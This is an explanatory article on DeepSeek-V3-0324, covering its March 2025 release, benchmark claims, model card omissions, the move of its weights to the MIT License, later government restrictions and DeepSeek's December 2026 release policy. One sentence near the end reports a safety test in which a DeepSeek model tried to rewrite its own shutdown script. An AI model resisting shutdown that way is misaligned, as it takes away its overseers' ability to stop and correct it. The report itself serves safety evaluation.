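# DeepSeek-V3-0324: The March 2025 Release and the Move of Its Weights to the MIT License

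## The March 2025 release and what came before it

DeepSeek-V3-0324 is a large language model that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 24 March 2025. It updates DeepSeek-V3, which the company released in December 2024, and the "0324" in its name is the date of the update. Anyone can download either model, but the licences differ. DeepSeek released the first V3 under its own licence, which prohibited uses including military use, harming minors and generating false information, as the education company DeepLearning.AI noted in its article *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*. It released V3-0324 under the MIT License, a widely used open-source licence that permits any use as long as copies include the copyright and licence notice.

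People noticed the licence at once, partly because DeepSeek had published the files with a blank description and no press release. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who was the first to report the upload, noted in his opening lines that the MIT licence was new. SiliconANGLE mentioned the licence in its headline the same day, *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025). The company was also under unusual scrutiny. Two months earlier, its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's US store, and its R1 model had helped set off a sell-off in US markets, as The Edge Malaysia recalled in its coverage of the update.

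### Terms

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are usually called parameters when people count them. Training adjusts billions of these numbers, a little at a time, until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it without the developer's help. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights, and V3-0324 is a later checkpoint of V3.

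Developers usually train a model in two stages. The first stage trains it on a vast amount of text and produces a base model, which can continue a passage fluently but has not yet learned to answer users. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. V3's post-training had two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from sample answers. In reinforcement learning, it produced its own answers, a scoring procedure graded them, and training made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek published both V3-Base and the finished chat model.

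The first stage takes far more computing than the second. According to DeepSeek's V3 README, a copy of which is in a user's Hugging Face repository, *Vincey54/DeepSeek-V3*, the whole training run took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, and the first stage took 2.664 million of those. Everything afterwards took roughly 0.1 million hours, under 5 percent of the total. A company that is happy with its base model can therefore redo the post-training a few months later with a small fraction of the original computing.

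R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of thought before giving its answer. V3 and V3-0324 are non-reasoning models, which answer directly, but both can still solve a fair number of mathematics problems. The model card is the README page that a developer publishes with the weights to describe the model and its use.

### From V3 to V3-0324

The first V3 also appeared on Hugging Face before its documentation. In a December 2024 post, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, Willison found the base model there with no model card and no announcement, so the blank page in March had a precedent. DeepSeek formally introduced V3 on 26 December 2024, with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its weights are divided into many specialised blocks and only a few are used for any given token. About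 37 billion of its parameters are active at a time.

For that release, DeepSeek put the repository's code under the MIT License and both the base and chat weights under its own DeepSeek Model License, which allowed commercial use subject to the restrictions mentioned above. The file with those terms, DeepSeek's *LICENSE-MODEL* (2024), has a single commit, dated 26 December 2024, so the separate licence was part of the release from the first day. The code loads and runs the model, but the stricter terms applied to the weights, which took millions of chip-hours to make.

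The policy changed with the next model, R1. On 20 January DeepSeek (2025) released both R1's code and its weights under the MIT License, announcing the change with the words "License Update!" In the same notice, DeepSeek began allowing customers to use the outputs of its API, the paid service through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, for fine-tuning and distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it behaves similarly. On the same day, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had distilled from R1.

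The January update did not apply to V3, even though DeepSeek had built R1 on top of it. For two months, developers could use R1 under the MIT License, while the V3 chat model still came with a list of forbidden uses.

DeepSeek uploaded V3-0324 late in the evening of 24 March, Chinese time, according to 刘 (2025), in *外界热议DeepSeek低调“上新”*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Willison, writing a few hours after the files appeared, found an empty README and 641 gigabytes of data. The README was blank for less than a day, since MT Newswires' *DeepSeek Rolls Out Upgraded V3-0324 Model* (2025) quoted from it at 06:39 US Eastern time the next morning.

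Several outlets wrote that there had been no announcement, which is correct if they meant a formal one. DeepSeek did tell its official user group that V3 had received a minor version upgrade and that people could try it on the website and in the app, as TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Launches V3 Model with Significant Improvements in Coding and Math* (2025) reported. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the company also switched its API to the new model on 24 March, so API users had it before the company had published anything about it for the wider public.

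In the formal notice, which followed on 25 March, DeepSeek (2025) claimed better reasoning, stronger front-end web development and smarter use of tools, and recommended the model for tasks that do not need complex reasoning. On a separate line, it announced that models were now under the MIT License, "just like DeepSeek-R1!" The company clearly regarded the licence as part of the news. When the *Global Times* asked what had improved in the new version, DeepSeek mentioned coding and mathematics and then the MIT License, which it said lowered the threshold for developers.

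### What was new in the model

The English notice is a short bulleted list that doesn't explain how DeepSeek made the update. According to the Chinese announcement, as reproduced by the Chinese technology blog 苏米客, V3-0324 uses the same base model as the earlier V3, and DeepSeek improved only the post-training. Organisations that already ran V3 on their own servers needed to replace only the checkpoint and tokenizer_config.json, a small configuration file that had changed because of tool calls, the structured requests that a model sends to another program, for example to run a search. The announcement also said that the downloadable version could take in up to 128,000 tokens at once, compared with 64,000 on DeepSeek's website, app and API.

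DeepSeek said it changed the post-training for V3-0324 by borrowing reinforcement learning techniques from the training of R1. The Chinese AI outlet 新智元 reported the same, based on the company's WeChat post, in *暴击GPT-4.5,DeepSeek-V3-0324官方报告出炉!系统提示、最佳温度全放出*. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, and in December it had already used an R1-series model to improve V3's post-training, distilling that model's habits of checking and reconsidering its work into V3. V3-0324 is still a non-reasoning model. In DeepSeek's app, users reached it by turning off "DeepThink", the button that switches on the reasoning model.

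DeepSeek's claim about the model's structure is easy to check, because anyone with the files can load them into software written for V3 and see whether they run. DeepSeek repeated the claim in the completed model card, where it called the structure "exactly the same as DeepSeek-V3". Outsiders have only DeepSeek's word for the claim about training. The only paper the card cites, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), dates from December and so cannot describe what DeepSeek did in the months after. The claim is still plausible, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can mark the answers automatically, as in mathematics and programming, and by DeepSeek's own figures the biggest gain came on a mathematics competition.

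### 671 or 685 billion parameters

Some press reports said instead that the new model was bigger. In *DeepSeek’s upgraded foundational model excels in coding and maths*, published in the *South China Morning Post*, Feng wrote that DeepSeek had upgraded V3 "by adding parameters" and gave the old model's size as 671 billion and the new one's as 685 billion. TechNode called it a slight increase. TMTPOST gave only the higher number and treated it as a significant upgrade.

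DeepSeek-V3-0324 has the same number of parameters as the original V3. Both models can be described as having 671 billion or 685 billion parameters, depending on whether the count includes a multi-token prediction module. In the original V3 README, DeepSeek noted that the files on Hugging Face total 685 billion parameters, with 671 billion in the main model and 14 billion in the module. A language model ordinarily learns to predict only the next token, but DeepSeek used the module to train V3 to predict further tokens as well, because it found that this improved the model. After training, the module can also speed up output through speculative decoding, in which it guesses upcoming tokens with little compute and the main model checks them.

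Journalists who compared the 671 billion parameters in DeepSeek's December announcement with the 685 billion on the Hugging Face page in March were comparing a count without the module to a count with it. Willison's December post confirms this, because he listed the original V3 at 685 billion parameters on the day he found it. The code-hosting company GitHub (2025) gave V3-0324's size as 671 billion when it added the model to its catalogue in April.

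The file sizes also suggest that the model stayed the same size, although Willison measured 687.9 gigabytes in December and 641 in March. The difference may be due to units, since a gigabyte can mean a billion bytes or, in the binary convention that much software follows, about 1.074 billion. If the March figure is in binary units, it equals about 688 billion bytes, the same as in December. That is also about the expected size, because DeepSeek stores most of the weights at one byte each.

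The Chinese announcement gave the size as "about 660B", lower than either of the other figures, and DeepSeek did not say how it arrived at that number. It is probably a rough figure, since the identical structure makes a smaller model very unlikely.

### Five months in the API

Customers of DeepSeek's API request a model by name, and the company decides which checkpoint that name refers to. On 24 March 2025, it switched "deepseek-chat", the name for its non-reasoning model, to V3-0324. Customers did not have to change their software, but they had no say in the switch. GitHub, which also hosted DeepSeek's models, announced on 8 April that it was offering V3-0324 and would deprecate the original V3 three days later.

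V3-0324 stayed in DeepSeek's API for 150 days. In May the company upgraded R1, which customers reached under the separate name "deepseek-reasoner", but did not change the chat model. On 21 August 2025, it replaced both with DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek (2025) presented this as one model with thinking and non-thinking modes, so that the company no longer needed a V3 for quick answers and an R1 for hard problems. "deepseek-chat" now led to the non-thinking mode. In an email to developers, *Important Update* (2025), DeepSeek said it would retire the older models.

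According to DeepSeek's model card for V3.1, the company built that model from the original V3 base checkpoint of December 2024, the same base as V3-0324, rather than from V3-0324 itself. It trained the checkpoint on about 840 billion more tokens, mostly to help it handle long documents, and then redid the post-training. The retirement of V3-0324 affected only DeepSeek's own service, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them under the MIT License. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for a series of later models, and in April 2026 it set 24 July 2026 as the date for retiring the name.

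## What the model card says and what it leaves out

The model card for V3-0324 is short. It lists improvements, four of them backed by scores, then gives advice on prompts and settings, a note on running the model locally, one sentence about the licence and a citation. Most of the page is prompts for developers to copy. The card was blank at first. In 2026, DeepSeek's listing on Hugging Face still showed the repository as last updated on 27 March 2025, so the card has probably not changed since that week.

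### The four scores

| Test | V3 | V3-0324 | Gain in points | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 81.2 | 5.3 | Answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, usually with ten options |
| GPQA | 59.1 | 68.4 | 9.3 | Answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at PhD level |
| AIME | 39.6 | 59.4 | 19.8 | Solve problems from a US competition for strong high-school mathematicians |
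| LiveCodeBench | 39.2 | 49.2 | 10.0 | Write programs that solve competition problems and pass a set of tests |

Each score is the percentage of problems the model got right. The AIME score rose by 19.8 percentage points, which is half of V3's score. A year's AIME has 30 problems across two papers, so V3-0324 solved about six more than V3 did. The MMLU-Pro gain was smaller, but V3 had less room to improve on that test. The share of wrong answers there fell from 24.1 to 18.8 percent, a drop of more than a fifth.

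DeepSeek did not state any test conditions in the card, such as which year's AIME, which part of GPQA and which months of LiveCodeBench problems it used, how many attempts the model had, or how long its answers could be. Microsoft, which offers the model on its Azure cloud service, reprinted the four figures in its catalogue and noted under "Benchmarking methodology" that DeepSeek had not supplied this information.

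Some of this can be inferred from other documents. The model card for V3.1 lists the same 68.4 under GPQA-Diamond (a harder subset of GPQA) and the same 59.4 under AIME 2024, both as Pass@1, the model's success rate on a single attempt. For the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek had run AIME 16 times at a temperature of 0.7, averaged the results and limited each answer to 8,192 tokens. It may well have done the same in March.

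Two of the card's scores for the original V3 differ from those in the December technical report. The AIME score is 39.2 in the report and 39.6 in the card. The gap is about two correct answers in 480, which a rerun would easily explain. On LiveCodeBench, the report has 40.5 with step-by-step reasoning and 37.6 without, and neither matches the card's 39.2. DeepSeek probably used a different set of problems. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new ones, so a score means little without the dates of the problems used. In the V3.1 card, V3-0324 scores 43.0 on problems from August 2024 to May 2025, 6.2 points below its March score.

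V3-0324 may also have seen the test problems in training, since the AIME 2024 problems had been public for about a year when DeepSeek released it. Both versions share a base model, so problems that leaked into pretraining would have helped both and cannot explain the gain on their own. Leaks into the new post-training data could explain it, but DeepSeek has published nothing about that data. The V3.1 card allows a partial check because it includes a score of 51.3 for V3-0324 on the 2025 exam, which students took only weeks before V3-0324's release. That is lower than its 59.4 on the 2024 exam but well above the old V3's 2024 score. The comparison is rough because the two exams may differ in difficulty.

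DeepSeek also chose which four tests to show. The V3.1 card gives more scores for V3-0324, and where they can be compared with December's figures for V3, the gains are modest. The score on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages, rose from 49.6 to 55.1. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from software projects, rose from 42.0 to 45.4, though DeepSeek used different software to test the two models.

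The card also gives no figures for answer length. In an experiment for the technical report, DeepSeek trained an older model, V2.5, on data derived from R1. Its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2, but its average answer grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens. If V3-0324 improved in a similar way, some of its gain comes from longer answers, which cost API customers more because they pay by the token.

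### Improvements without numbers

DeepSeek gave no measurements for the rest of the list. It wrote that the model's front-end code (the part of a website or game that users see) runs more reliably and that the results look better. In its change log, DeepSeek worded the first point as "Improved accuracy in code generation", which is a different claim because code can run without doing what the user wanted.

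Several of the claims concern Chinese. DeepSeek said the model's Chinese writing was closer to R1's style and better in medium and long pieces, and that the model gave more detailed answers when users asked for reports based on web searches. DeepSeek also listed better translation, letter writing and rewriting over several turns of a conversation. Most of these improvements are matters of taste and hard to score.

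Function calling (the tool calls described earlier) is easier to measure. DeepSeek claimed higher accuracy and said it had fixed "issues from previous V3 versions", but didn't say what they were. When it upgraded R1 two months later, it did publish function-calling scores, from a test that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop.

### Prompts and temperature

The model card's practical advice lets developers imitate DeepSeek's own website and app. It starts with the system prompt, the text that a chatbot's operator places before the user's first message. DeepSeek's prompt is two short lines in Chinese that identify the model as DeepSeek Chat, made by DeepSeek, and give the current date. The prompt has to supply the date because the model's weights do not change after training. It contains no rules about what to refuse, so any caution in the model's answers must come from its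 training or from separate filters.

DeepSeek supplied a template for uploaded files that puts the file's name and contents before the user's question. The web-search template, which comes in Chinese and English versions, is much longer. It numbers the search results and includes instructions to cite them by number after the relevant sentence, ignore irrelevant results, draw on several pages and reply in the user's language. The instructions also limit lists to ten points and call for answers to essay prompts and other creative tasks to be as long as possible.

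Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At each step, the model assigns a score to every possible next token. The software divides these scores by the temperature, converts them into probabilities and draws a token. The lower the temperature, the more often it draws the most likely tokens. If only two tokens are plausible and their probabilities are 75 and 25 percent at a temperature of 1.0, they become about 97.5 and 2.5 percent at 0.3.

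DeepSeek considers 0.3 the best setting for V3-0324 and uses it on its website and in its app. Many API customers, however, leave the temperature at the default of 1.0. DeepSeek's servers therefore convert the number that a customer sends:

- From 0 to 1, model temperature = 0.3 × API temperature.
- Above 1 and up to 2, model temperature = API temperature − 0.7.

An API temperature of 0.5 becomes a model temperature of 0.15, 1.0 becomes 0.3, and 1.5 becomes 0.8. To run the model at 1.0, a customer has to set the API temperature to 1.7.

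People who run the weights on their own machines get no such conversion. If they copy a temperature of 1.0 from software written for DeepSeek's API, the model's output will be far more random than it was through the API. To match the API, they need to enter 0.3. The difference also affects comparisons of test results, because the API converts a requested temperature of 0.7 to 0.21, while a local setting of 0.7 is used unchanged.

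DeepSeek referred readers to the V3 repository for other instructions on local use and to the repository of the older V2.5 model for the format of function calls. It warned that Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, did not yet support the model directly. The licence section is a single sentence: "This repository and the model weights are licensed under the MIT License."

### What is missing

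On 25 March, TechNode's *DeepSeek upgrades V3 model with more parameters open source shift* (2025) noted that DeepSeek had not released a system card, a longer document in which some developers report how they tested a model for risks. The model card does not make up for this. A reader concerned with safety would look in vain for:

- results of safety tests, for example how often the model produces harmful content when users try to trick it into doing so
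- refusal rates, for harmful requests and also for harmless ones that the model turns down by mistake
- tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons
- known limits, apart from the unspecified function-calling problems that DeepSeek said it had fixed
- intended or forbidden uses
- a description of the data used for the update.

DeepSeek may have run safety tests without publishing the results. The card's gaps matter more for an open-weight model than for one available only through its developer's service, because a company that downloads the weights doesn't get whatever filters and monitoring DeepSeek has on its own servers. Microsoft added a safety warning about V3 to its catalogue and recommended a content filter. DeepSeek's card has no comparable advice.

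The technical report gives some of the training details that the model card omits. It describes the base model's training text in general terms, with a larger share of mathematics and programming than for V2 and more languages besides English and Chinese. This description still applies to V3-0324. The report also covers the original post-training, which DeepSeek changed for the March release. The original used 1.5 million examples, some generated by an internal R1 model and others generated by V2.5 and checked by people.

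In the report, DeepSeek also acknowledged that V3 did worse than OpenAI's GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in English. V3 answered 24.9 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2 percent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek attributed this to its decision to spend more of the training on Chinese knowledge.

The report has no section on safety. One table has a "Safety" column, in which V3 scores 87.0, but that score comes from RewardBench, which tests how well a model judges other models' answers. A model can be good at picking the safer of two answers and still give a dangerous one itself. DeepSeek also wrote that it had used constitutional AI, a method in which a model grades answers against written principles, but it did not publish the principles.

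### Stanford's transparency assessment

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about their models and practices, using 100 indicators worth one point each. DeepSeek received 32 points and the average was about 41, according to the project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2025). IBM, which also releases open-weight models, received 95.

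Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) evaluates DeepSeek on R1, not V3-0324. DeepSeek did not submit a report on itself, so the researchers collected the information from the company's public documents.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek no points for publishing risk evaluations at release, naming outside evaluators, setting risk thresholds (levels of danger at which it would delay or change a release) or providing documentation for responsible use. DeepSeek could have earned the last three points by stating that it had no such evaluators, thresholds or documentation, so these zeros reflect a lack of disclosure and do not prove that it did no work on safety. It also received a zero for not disclosing how far its training data overlaps with its test questions. Wan and colleagues found that none of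 the 13 companies disclosed this adequately.

DeepSeek earned points for releasing the weights, describing the model's structure, publishing capability tests and listing risks it had considered. The R1 paper also describes a stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model less harmful. DeepSeek earned a point for disclosing this safety measure, but none for evidence that it worked. V3-0324 has no paper, so it would probably have scored no better than R1 on the questions about risk.

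One of the zeros, for version control, concerns V3-0324 directly. The researchers noted that the API name "deepseek-chat" pointed to V3-0324 at the time, and they withheld the point because DeepSeek had not disclosed how it retires old versions or tells users about the change.

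## What changed when the weights moved to the MIT License

The DeepSeek Model License is older than V3. DeepSeek (2023) dated it 23 October 2023 and wrote it for large generative models in general. It gives anyone a permanent, worldwide right to copy, modify and distribute the model without paying, and companies can sell products that use it. The limits concern what people do with the model. Attachment A, a list at the end of the licence, contains eleven use restrictions, which forbid people to use the model or its derivatives:

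- to break the law or infringe other people's rights, or to spread content that regulations treat as inappropriate
- for military purposes "in any way"
- to spread false information in order to harm others, to defame, disparage or harass people, or to generate or spread personal information without authorisation
- to exploit or harm minors, or to manipulate members of a vulnerable group in a way that is likely to cause harm
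- to make fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights or create a binding obligation, or to discriminate against people because of their social behaviour, personal characteristics or membership of a legally protected group.

Most of this text comes from the OpenRAIL licences, a family of AI licences that allow free reuse except for a list of forbidden uses. BigScience (2022), the research project behind the language model BLOOM, published a general version in August 2022. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) followed four days later and adapted it for image generators such as Stable Diffusion. DeepSeek's licence follows the CompVis text almost word for word, so the differences show what DeepSeek itself wanted.

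DeepSeek added the bans on military use and on regulated "inappropriate content". It also widened the rule on personal information, which in the CompVis version covers only information that someone could use to harm a person. It dropped the bans on giving medical advice and on uses in law enforcement, the courts and immigration. It removed the requirement that users make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. According to the RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, some people had objected that this requirement could force users to switch to a worse model. DeepSeek put the agreement under Chinese law and gave the courts of Hangzhou exclusive jurisdiction, whereas CompVis had named no law or court.

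### How the restrictions spread to other users

Paragraphs 4 and 5 of the licence require anyone who distributes the model to include the use restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreement with the recipient, and to give the recipient notice of the restrictions and a copy of the licence. Distribution includes offering the model through a website or an API. If a software company fine-tuned V3 and sold the result to a hospital, the hospital had to accept the restrictions too, and so did anyone the hospital passed the model to. The software company could add its own terms but could not remove the restrictions.

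The duty also applies to "Derivatives of the Model", which DeepSeek defined broadly to include modified versions of the weights and separate models distilled from V3 to perform similarly. DeepSeek claimed no rights in the model's outputs, but it forbade uses of them that conflict with the licence.

In paragraph 7 of the earlier licence, DeepSeek reserved the right to restrict use that violated the licence, "remotely or otherwise". DeepSeek can easily restrict its API customers, but it has no connection to weights on someone else's server. For people who downloaded the model, the clause therefore adds little to DeepSeek's ability to complain or sue.

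### What the MIT License grants

The MIT License is less than 200 words long. DeepSeek's *MIT License* file for R1 changes the standard wording of the grant only by putting DeepSeek's name in the copyright line. People may use, copy, modify, distribute, sublicense and sell the software "without restriction". The only condition is that copies and substantial portions include the copyright and permission notice. The rest of the license disclaims warranties and liability.

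| | DeepSeek Model License | MIT License |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Free | Free |
| Forbidden uses | Eleven | None |
| Pass-through duty | Yes, for recipients and users | None |
| Models trained on outputs | Derivatives, if the aim is similar performance | No mention |
| Modified files | Must carry a notice of the change | No such duty |
| Patents | Express licence | No mention |
| Duration | "Perpetual" and "irrevocable" | Neither word appears |
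| Remote restriction | DeepSeek reserves the right | No mention |
| Law and courts | China, Hangzhou | No mention |

Users lost an explicit patent licence in the move to the MIT License. A patent can cover a method, so running software can infringe one even if the software was copied lawfully. The old licence gave users a licence to any DeepSeek patents that the model necessarily infringed. Users lost that patent licence if they sued anyone claiming that the model infringed a patent. The MIT text does not mention patents. Many lawyers think that its permission to "use" and "sell" software implies a patent licence, but an implied licence is easier to dispute than a written one. The practical risk is probably small, because DeepSeek would have to sue people for using a model that it had invited them to use. Neither licence protects users from other companies' patents.

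### Three cases

It is uncertain whether a bank would breach the old licence by having the model read loan applications and refuse some of them without human involvement. Attachment A covers fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, and people generally have no legal right to a loan. An automatic approval arguably fits the clause better than a refusal, since a loan contract creates a binding obligation. The bank would be in clearer breach if its refusals fell more heavily on a protected group, because the discrimination clauses cover the effect of a use as well as its purpose.

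Under the MIT License, the bank only has to consider the law, which can be stricter than Attachment A. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

In the second case, a defence contractor fine-tunes the weights to summarise maintenance reports for an army. The old licence forbids this because it bans all military use, even harmless office work, and the ban covers derivatives such as the fine-tuned model. The contractor would also have to forbid military use in its contract with the army. Under the MIT License, it can sell the model if it keeps the notice. The licence change matters more here than for the bank, because ordinary law rarely stops a contractor from supplying a language model to its own country's army.

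A start-up might instead have the model answer 500,000 questions and train a small model on the answers. The old licence allowed this, but the small model inherited all eleven restrictions, even though it contained none of V3's weights. A spam filter trained on V3's labels probably wasn't a derivative, though, because its maker wasn't trying to make it perform like V3.

DeepSeek would have had trouble enforcing this rule against anyone who never accepted the licence, such as someone who found the 500,000 answers on a website. The MIT License has no equivalent rule. The small model is probably not a copy or a substantial portion of V3-0324, so the start-up would not need to include DeepSeek's notice.

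### Why DeepSeek could change the licence

V3-0324 uses the V3 base model, which DeepSeek had released under the old licence. That licence requires derivatives to carry the same restrictions, but DeepSeek could still choose the MIT License because this requirement applies only to licensees. The agreement is between DeepSeek and "You", meaning whoever uses the permissions it grants, and DeepSeek needs no permission to use its own model. The grant was also non-exclusive, so DeepSeek could offer the model to others on different terms. An outside company that did the same post-training on V3-Base would have had to keep the restrictions.

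DeepSeek could give away only its own rights, not those of people whose writing or personal data was in the training text. In the old licence, DeepSeek warned that the model might contain such material and made users responsible for handling it lawfully. The MIT text has no such warning, but it offers no warranty against infringement, so users bear much the same risk.

The December 2024 weights stayed under the DeepSeek licence. DeepSeek has not changed the licence file in the V3 repository since that release. Alibaba Cloud's *开源模型协议条款说明*, a list of open-model licences that also covers DeepSeek's 2026 models, still gives the DeepSeek licence for "deepseek-v3" and the MIT License for R1, V3.1, V3.2 and V4. Someone who wants a chat model can avoid the old terms by using V3-0324, but those terms still apply to the original base model.

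Having two licences also confused people, including lawyers. In April 2025, Teplitskiy, Howard and Kouadio advised companies in *Open Source Licensing Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Application* that the trained R1 model came with use restrictions, including a ban on military use. DeepSeek had released R1's weights three months earlier under the MIT License, which has no such restrictions.

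### Did the restrictions do any good?

The RAIL Initiative argues that use restrictions give developers some control over how people use their models. A developer who discovers misuse can contact the user, ask the hosting platform to take the model down, or go to court. A takedown request takes little effort, and platforms have good reason to remove material that breaches a licence. It works best against someone who openly publishes a derivative without the restrictions, but it does not affect a model running privately on a company's servers.

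Restrictions may also deter people even if nobody sues. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell wrote that a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well, at least on people who read the terms and can be found and held to account. Restrictions are therefore more likely to deter a defence contractor with a legal department than an anonymous scammer.

Mitchell's main complaint was about the drafting. The licence requires distributors to make the restrictions enforceable, but it is unclear who may enforce them and whether anyone must. If a company improves a model and a customer uses the new version to harass someone, the victim and the original developer may both lack a claim under the licence. Mitchell also could not tell whether the duty to "require" users to comply means calling out violators, threatening them or suing them. DeepSeek copied both passages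 without clarifying them.

Several of the restrictions are also vague. The ban on disparaging others, read literally, covers a harsh restaurant review. The meaning of "inappropriate content" depends on whose regulations apply, and since Chinese law governs the agreement, a user abroad could reasonably worry that it forbids political content that is legal in their own country. The choice of Hangzhou's courts also makes enforcement harder for DeepSeek, which might need a foreign court to recognise a Chinese judgment before it could stop a user elsewhere.

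It is also uncertain whether copyright protects weights, because it traditionally protects the work of human authors and a training program sets weights automatically. If copyright does not apply, the restrictions have to work as a contract, which is hard to enforce against someone who got the files from a third party and never agreed to the terms. The MIT License has a similar problem because it was written for software, and the RAIL Initiative says that existing open-source licences do not cover models. This matters less for a permissive licence, because if nobody owns rights in the weights, users don't need its permission.

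DeepSeek is not publicly known to have relied on Attachment A in any lawsuit or takedown. This is weak evidence that it never enforced the attachment's restrictions, because companies usually send warning letters in private. The restrictions probably mostly affected established companies, particularly in military work, where no other rule was likely to replace them. They offered little protection against people who meant to do harm. Once DeepSeek removed them, ordinary businesses no longer had to check eleven loosely worded clauses and copy them into every customer contract.

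### Limits outside the licence

Users of V3-0324 still have to obey the law. Those who use it through a cloud service must also follow the provider's terms, which may forbid things that the MIT License allows.

Governments can also restrict the model. Texas, New York and Virginia had acted against the use of DeepSeek in state government by February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security made public an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have. The order relied on a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing, according to Farrell's *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (2026).

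Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) gives the fullest account of the order. DHS dated the order 24 July and gave agencies 60 days to request an exception. The order became public almost three months later, so if the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended about four weeks before that. The order exempts national security systems, though Bot Mutiny mentions a separate December 2025 law on DeepSeek in intelligence systems.

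Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, which collects personal data and sends prompts to servers in China. They do not apply to an agency that runs V3-0324 on its own machines. But DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other security flaws, and its order covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reported that the order also applies to contractors and subcontractors. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* pointed out that it is not a nationwide ban, so private companies can keep using the model for other customers.

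The order raises the same question as the start-up in the third case. Brand and Lambert (2026) write in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that it is unclear whether the order covers fine-tuned models or models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. They cite Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose training has relied heavily on DeepSeek models. The old DeepSeek licence did address this point in its definition of derivatives.

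### Later licences and the December 2026 policy

DeepSeek has kept using the MIT License, including for V4.1-Flash-1017, released in October 2026. Brand and Lambert found that choice notable at a time when other developers' licences were becoming more customised and exclusionary. Alibaba Cloud lists several models from DeepSeek's Chinese competitors Moonshot and MiniMax under a "Modified MIT License".

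On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on serious risks from its models. The policy sets conditions for releasing weights but does not bring back restrictions on using them. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek reasons that a developer has less control over a model once its weights are public. DeepSeek will therefore test each model without the safety filters that run on its servers before releasing the weights. It will also approve the weights separately from the online service, so a model might be available through the API but not for download.

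The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest existing open-weight model and with the leading models available only as a service:

- L1: The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can release the weights after the usual safety tests.
- L2: The model equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to certain "red lines", reduce the risks and get approval from its ethics committee.
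- L3: The model equals or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can release the weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, product and other teams, and it can invite outside experts. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will also have to state in future model cards which risks it evaluated and why it released the model. The V3-0324 card doesn't list the risks DeepSeek evaluated or explain why it released the model.

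Removing a provider's filters can change test results considerably. According to ChinaTechNews, the safety organisation Concordia AI found about a week before the policy appeared that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them.

The policy leaves DeepSeek considerable discretion because it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit the company to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. Liu doubted that companies would keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. The policy also compares DeepSeek's models with others, so whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek can release more dangerous models of its own under the L1 rules, without the committee's approval.

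## How outsiders received and tested the model

The first people to try V3-0324 had only the model files to work with. Within hours of the upload, Awni Hannun, a machine learning researcher at Apple, had it running on a Mac Studio, a $9,499 desktop computer with 512 GB of memory. Willison reported that the model produced more than 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

The full 641 GB would not have fitted in that memory. Hannun compressed the files to 352 GB with 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in about four bits instead of eight and loses some accuracy. The speed comes from the mixture-of-experts design, because the computer reads only the active weights for each token, roughly 20 GB after compression.

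SiliconANGLE wrote that the release appeared to be more hardware-efficient than the original V3, but it probably misread Hannun's result. The two models have the same structure, so the original should run just as fast on the same Mac after the same compression. Under the new licence, people who publish compressed copies no longer had to attach DeepSeek's use restrictions.

Willison also gave the model his usual informal test, asking it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing included both, but they looked "disassembled".

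### Tests of capability

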